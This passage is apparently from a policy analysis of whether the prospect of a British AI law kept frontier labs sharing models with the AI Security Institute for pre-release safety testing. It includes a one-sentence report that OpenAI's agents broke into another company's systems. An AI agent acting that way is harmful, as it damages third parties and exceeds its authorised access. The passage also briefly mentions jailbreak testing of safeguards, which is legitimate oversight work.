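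A duty to test AI models should provoke less opposition than the order to Apple did. That order threatened the privacy of American customers, while a safety test protects people in both countries, and American officials run such tests themselves. The administration also reversed its September request after British lobbying. But the Apple case suggests that a narrow law would be easier to defend than one covering every model a lab owned. Ministers would have to choose between a duty wide enough to cover a model like Mythos 5.1 and one the US government would probably tolerate.

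### Would joint rules work better?

Britain would have more leverage over American companies if it acted with other countries. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing in September 2026, along with a possible international oversight body.

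A lab might skip a British launch to avoid a test, but it could hardly stay out of two dozen countries with joint rules. Joint rules could also mean less work for labs if each country accepted the others' results, because a lab would submit each model only once. The Institute would be an obvious place to run the tests. Washington would also find it harder to retaliate, since it would have to confront many trading partners at once.

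None of these measures would override an American export order. The June controls applied to every foreign country, and a group of allies can lose access as suddenly as a single country. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access with the governments that control the technology. For Britain, the most useful guarantee would be a standing American licence for the Institute to test new models, whatever restrictions applied to other foreigners. Without one, the duty in a British Act would fail under the next export order. Parliament cannot legislate for such a licence, however, and a president could withdraw it.

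Ministers could legislate before they finished negotiating. An Act could immediately create the regulator and the duty to notify, and leave the compulsory tests to start when ministers made regulations. Britain would then have the testing requirement ready to bring into force alongside its partners, and the regulator could spend the months before then recruiting staff and agreeing with the labs how the tests would run.

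## Did the prospect of a law keep the labs cooperating?

The prospect of a law probably had only a small effect. Labour's promise of a bill may have helped bring OpenAI and Anthropic to the Institute in 2024, but both labs went on sharing models after a bill had become unlikely. When Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026, ministers recovered the Institute's access by lobbying Washington. The effect of the labs' cooperation on the prospect of a law is easier to document, because ministers repeatedly cited the Institute's work with the labs when MPs and peers asked for one.

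### When would a lab share a model?

Labs may have given the Institute access partly to avoid making a British law more likely or harsher. This could be true even if nobody made an explicit threat, as long as the labs' policy staff believed ministers would react badly to a refusal and gave that some weight.

A simple rule makes the idea easier to test. A lab shares a model when

B + p × L > C

B is the direct benefit of being tested, such as learning about a weakness before criminals find it. C is the burden of sharing, including staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. L is the lab's loss if a law passes, and p is how much sharing reduces the chance of that law. If the chance is 50% when the lab refuses and 40% when it shares, p is 0.10.

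The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | B | p | L | C | B + p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill is possible | 4 | 0.10 | 50 | 6 | 9 | Shares |
| The bill is almost dead | 4 | 0.01 | 50 | 6 | 4.5 | Refuses |
| The bill is certain to pass | 4 | 0 | 50 | 6 | 4 | Refuses |
| The lab wants the law | 4 | 0.10 | −20 | 6 | 2 | Refuses |
| Testing is very useful to the lab | 8 | 0 | 50 | 6 | 8 | Shares |
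| Another government objects to sharing | 4 | 0.10 | 50 | 15 | 9 | Refuses |

The prospect of a law changes the lab's decision only when B is smaller than C and p × L makes up the difference, as in the first row. A lab that finds testing very useful will share anyway, but if ministers are promising a bill at the time, an outsider could easily mistake that promise for the reason.

The threat of a law gives a lab almost no reason to share when the bill is dead, because there is no law left to prevent, or when the bill is certain to pass, because nothing the lab does will stop it. The threat is strongest when the bill's passage is uncertain. If a lab wants the law, perhaps because it would bind a rival, the prospect of preventing it becomes a reason not to share.

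The rule treats the law's harshness as fixed, though cooperation might reduce it. Suppose a law is certain, but a cooperative lab can expect a milder version, with a burden of 45 units instead of 50. Sharing is then worth 5 units to the lab even though p is zero. A lab might therefore cooperate to get a milder law even if it could not prevent one.

On this reasoning, the bill that Peter Kyle described in November 2024 was a weak threat, because a lab that already meant to keep its testing agreement would have lost little except the freedom to withdraw. The labs that had not been sharing had the most to fear. Each lab also had some reason to rely on the others to cooperate, since a law would burden all of them and ministers could still call the voluntary system a success as long as most of the leading labs took part.

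### Did access weaken as the bill receded?

If the prospect of a law kept the labs cooperating, the AI Security Institute's access should have been best while a bill was possible and should have declined after ministers lost interest.

The events of 2024 fit fairly well with the idea that the prospect of a law encouraged the labs to cooperate. In April, according to Politico, only Google DeepMind had given the Institute a model before release. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had also done so, and between those dates Labour had promised binding regulation and won an election. But the Politico story had embarrassed the labs, the British and American institutes had agreed to test models together, and sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Any of these could also have led the labs to share their models. Anthropic announced its first such test the month Labour published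 its manifesto, so it had probably arranged the test before the manifesto came out.

Cooperation began before any party had promised a bill. The Star traces the Institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and three lab chiefs, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Sunak recalled the three saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The companies then promised Sunak access, though he was saying publicly that he would not rush to regulate.

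The labs may still have thought that cooperating would keep Rishi Sunak from legislating. In February 2024, his government listed doubts about their cooperation among its conditions for considering binding rules. No British government has come closer to saying publicly that refusing to cooperate could lead to a law.

The record from 2025 fits badly with the idea that the prospect of a law kept the labs cooperating. In July, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the Institute statutory powers, and the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October, a peer asked about binding functions for the Institute and got much the same answer, also published by Parallel Parliament. In December, a speaker called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill that session (Parallel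 Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Any lab's policy team could have read these exchanges and concluded that legislation was no longer a threat.

The labs did not pull back from cooperating when the bill was delayed. Google was late with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a month after the bill's first reported postponement, as would be expected if the prospect of a law had kept the labs cooperating. But later that year the Institute received Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 before release, along with versions of OpenAI's models that did not refuse requests. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, again left out the frontier bill. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following month, and said that the US government, the Institute and others had first spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards, according to Quartz (2026).

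Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 followed months of American intervention in who could use its models, which explains the timing better than the fact that a bill looked unlikely. As Burnham prepared to take office, Manthorpe had written in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority.

The prediction could still be right, because models became much better at hacking during these two years, which made tests of their safeguards more valuable to the labs. The Decoder reports that the Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. If B was rising that quickly, it could have offset a fall in p × L. The prospect of a law might then have mattered in 2024 and become unnecessary by 2026.

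### Did the labs with most to lose in Britain cooperate most?

A law should worry a lab more if the lab has staff, offices and customers within reach of a British court. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was the first to share a model and is the only lab whose published memorandum promises access to its models. OpenAI is also expanding in Britain. It announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco, and that researchers there would "own key components" of its frontier model development, according to MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026).

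Anthropic, based in San Francisco, fits less well with the prediction that labs with more to lose in Britain would cooperate more. More of its models than Google's appear in the public record of tests before release, though that partly reflects what the Institute has chosen to publish. Google's lateness with Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits the prediction poorly, since Google had more to lose in Britain than most labs.

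Meta and xAI fit worst with the idea that the prospect of a law kept the labs cooperating. Millions of people in Britain use Meta's apps and X, the social network where xAI offers Grok, and both companies have already had to deal with British online safety law. Yet neither is known to have shared an unreleased model with the Institute, though the Institute may never have asked for one.

xAI and Microsoft have agreed to let the American government test their models. Microsoft has a large British business but has not publicly promised the Institute access before release. Tech Policy Press reports that CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a day after news broke of a White House proposal to vet models. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the proposal may not have caused the agreements. Still, the American case fits the hypothesis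 that the prospect of a law keeps labs cooperating more closely than anything that happened in Britain, and it involved the companies' own government.

### What reasons did the labs give?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly said that it shared a model with the Institute to avoid a British law. That is weak evidence that the prospect of a law did not influence them, because a company would gain nothing by admitting that motive.

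Both companies give safety as their reason for cooperating. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises reports from autumn 2025 in which they presented the work with the British and American institutes as a way to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. George Osborne, the former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said at a London event in June 2026 that the company did not wait for governments to prompt it and took its obligations "very seriously" (Quartz, 2026).

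The nearest example of an open bargain over testing and regulation comes from California. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI recommended that the state treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice. This would have let OpenAI's voluntary agreement with a government tester count in place of a legal duty. The letter is good evidence that OpenAI's policy staff saw testing agreements as useful in arguments about regulation. It does not show that OpenAI signed the agreement for that reason, and it does not concern the UK.

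OpenAI's most direct statement on British legislation supports a bill. UKTN's *OpenAI 'in favour' of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) reports that Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of UK policy, said at Labour's conference in September 2024 that the company was "in favour of legislation", including legislation to "incentivise AI safety". That same month OpenAI said it had given the Institute early access to o1. If Smith meant what she said, OpenAI was not sharing o1 to prevent a law. But the new government had just promised legislation, so a company that wanted good relations with it had an obvious reason to welcome the plan, and Smith did not endorse a particular duty to submit models.

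Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to be more open about safety, in September 2025, but said it preferred federal legislation, according to CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has taken a well-documented public position on the British bill, although Nick Clegg's complaint in 2024 about jumping through hoops in every country suggests that Meta did not want a bill.

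### Why did OpenAI ask for binding rules?

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). His proposal was for the US Congress, so it is evidence of OpenAI's attitude to binding rules in general, not a request for a British bill.

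The details make the offer look less generous. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, the framework OpenAI favours would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let CAISI block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Such a law would add little burden for OpenAI, because the company already lets CAISI test its models. In the rule, L would be close to zero, or negative if the law placed new burdens on competitors that had been doing less.

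The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes a similar point, that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list. When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility of a commercial motive, since expensive rules would keep competitors out. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked the state to spare smaller developers rules that only large firms could afford. This is evidence against a motive to exclude small competitors, but OpenAI could still have that motive toward large rivals.

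OpenAI had other reasons to want a law that month. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to prefer one known set of rules to a dispute in every state. Some of OpenAI's leaders may simply have been worried. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, but none of them would make a lab fear the kind of law it was asking for.

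A British bill could have been more demanding than OpenAI's American proposal, which leaves out the power to halt a release that the Commons business committee wants. A lab can sincerely support a law on testing and still cooperate with testers in the hope that ministers won't ask for more.

### Did refusing bring a legal threat?

If labs cooperate because they fear a law, a refusal should lead ministers to threaten one, and the threat should lead the lab to give way. Events in September and October 2026 followed roughly that order.

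After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A week after the news spread, a government spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough. Narayan then told Liam Byrne that he was considering every option, and access returned in October.

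These were mild threats, and it isn't clear that they were a response to Anthropic. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September, the day before the news spread widely, that the government was already "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. In his letter to Byrne, Narayan also said that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week. He dismissed the need for a bill before access returned, in remarks Breese reported on 8 October, and a minister trying to frighten Anthropic with legislation would hardly have done that.

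The return of access is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Stan (2026), in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, described a reversal of American policy, and the UK government tabled its AI amendment to the Cyber Bill a week later. Nobody involved has suggested that American officials had heard about the amendment and wanted to prevent it, though they may have.

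The 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is another test. That July the government declined to promise the Institute statutory powers, yet Google gave the Institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. Access improved without ministers threatening to legislate, though the open letter from parliamentarians may have made Google think about legislation.

The labs' reluctance in early 2024 is the only episode in which access was poor, a credible promise of a law followed, and access then improved. It is also the episode in which the most other factors could explain the improvement.

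### Other reasons to share

The best rival explanation is that the labs find the Institute's testing useful. Its staff have found weaknesses that the labs then fixed. A lab would find it harder to hire people with access to secret intelligence about weapons programmes than to hire good hackers. Stan, citing Bloomberg, calls the Institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. This explanation also accounts for cooperation after 2025, when the bill was becoming less likely and the models were becoming more dangerous.

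Testing also helps a lab's reputation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it could say that neither the Institute nor the other testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Campaigners also compare the labs in public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic for committing to outside audits and criticised the industry because some of its audits were not genuinely independent. Concern for reputation fits the Gemini dispute well, but it did not stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos 5.1, even though the company must have expected criticism once the news came out. The composer and campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

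Published commitments explain less, since Meta and xAI signed the same Seoul commitments as the more cooperative labs. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten more voluntary principles, named after Dumfries House, after two months of negotiations, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These principles came too late to explain the earlier access. Labs may also make commitments to avoid regulation, so any effect the commitments have could be partly due to the prospect of a law.

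Agreements with CAISI probably made it easier for labs to share with the Institute. Once a lab has prepared a model and its documents for American testers, it can give the same material to their British partners with little extra work, as in the joint tests of 2024. This connection also made the Institute vulnerable in 2026, when American officials wanted to test models first.

EU law is a plausible influence on the labs' general habits. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Labs evidently change their behaviour when a law has a set date, which the British bill never had for long. OpenAI has said it will keep strengthening how it complies with the EU's AI Act. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than a year after the AI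 Security Institute's first tests, and they don't require a lab to share anything with a British body. In September 2026, the EU's technology chief was still describing a framework for testing before release as work in progress, according to Axios (2026).

The labs also want to do business with the British government. The government announced in 2025 that OpenAI's models already supported several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, including one that sorts public responses to consultations. Refusing to let the same government test a model would be awkward for a supplier. The formal link is weak, however, because the government's memorandum with OpenAI leaves future procurement decisions open. These ties also give the labs influence over ministers. Narayan said in October that two pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems.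 A government that relies on the models for its defence has less reason to confront the companies that make them.

Personal connections may also have helped. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah complained, in a letter published by the House of Commons, that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research funder. Clifford had earlier advised the Prime Minister on AI. People who know both sides can help arrange access, but they can also help a company find out whether a threatened bill is serious.

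### Cooperation as an argument against a law

Former and current ministers have cited the Institute's relationship with the labs as a reason not to regulate them. Sunak was the bluntest, telling Parmy Olson in November 2025 that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" and that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the London testers. Olson (2025) noted in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* how far he had moved since organising the Bletchley summit. By then Sunak had become a senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment that the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* examined for conflicts with his former job. The role is a reason to discount his advice a little, but he had also opposed early regulation as prime minister.

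Labour ministers usually made the point less directly. In a Lords exchange about superintelligence, published by Westminster Brief, a peer asked the government to start discussing safety controls with other countries. The minister replied that the Institute's work with developers gave Britain "good insight" into what they were building. In May 2026 an MP asked how the government was ensuring that companies developed AI responsibly, and Narayan listed the Institute first, according to Westminster Brief. A minister also cited pre-release testing when rejecting AI amendments to the Cyber Bill.

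Even some critics of the delay praised the voluntary system in terms that made a law sound less urgent. A speaker in a January 2026 debate complained that the government had stalled on its promise of binding rules, but said the Institute provided a safety check "without stunting innovation", according to Westminster Brief. If the existing check works without holding back innovation, ministers will struggle to find parliamentary time for a new one.

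The labs' cooperation could have been a way of avoiding a law only if it made a law less likely. Judging by ministers' own arguments, it probably did for at least some of the period. But evidence that the labs cooperated for this reason is missing, and they could have benefited from the effect without intending it.

The labs' cooperation probably had only a modest effect on whether ministers promised a law. Kyle praised that cooperation and promised a bill anyway, and the pursuit of growth gave ministers a separate reason to delay. In the autumn of 2026, even Anthropic's public refusal did not lead ministers to promise legislation, which also suggests that the effect was small. But Washington had asked for the refusal, so ministers had less reason to punish Anthropic than if the company had acted alone.

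If the threat of a law makes labs cooperate, that cooperation also weakens the threat, because ministers conclude that they don't need a bill and the labs then have less to fear from refusing. After that, cooperation depends on how useful the tests are and on what other governments want. This sequence fits the events of 2024 to 2026 quite well, but the same events could have happened if no lab had ever worried about a British law.

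### How much weight can the hypothesis bear?

Labour's promise plausibly had some influence on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The timing fits, and ministers had said that binding rules might follow if cooperation failed. Even then, the promise is unlikely to have been the main reason the labs cooperated, since they had made their pledges to Sunak and the bill Kyle described would have required little of them. From mid-2025, the effect was probably very small. It is very unlikely that fear of British legislation restored access in October 2026.

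There is better evidence that cooperation weakened the case for a law, because ministers said so in public, but how much it did so is still a guess.

These conclusions rest on only three labs, with one clear refusal, one late delivery and a slow start. The labs also knew about each other's choices, so they aren't three independent cases. As the bill became less likely, the models were becoming more dangerous and the American government was taking more control of them. There are too few cases to separate the effects of these changes on the labs' cooperation.

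Private threats would be especially hard to detect. If a minister had told a lab in 2024 that refusing would bring a tougher bill, and the lab had complied, the public would have seen only a voluntary test. Minutes of meetings between ministers and labs, or a lab's internal advice on whether to share a particular model, would be better evidence than any comparison of dates.
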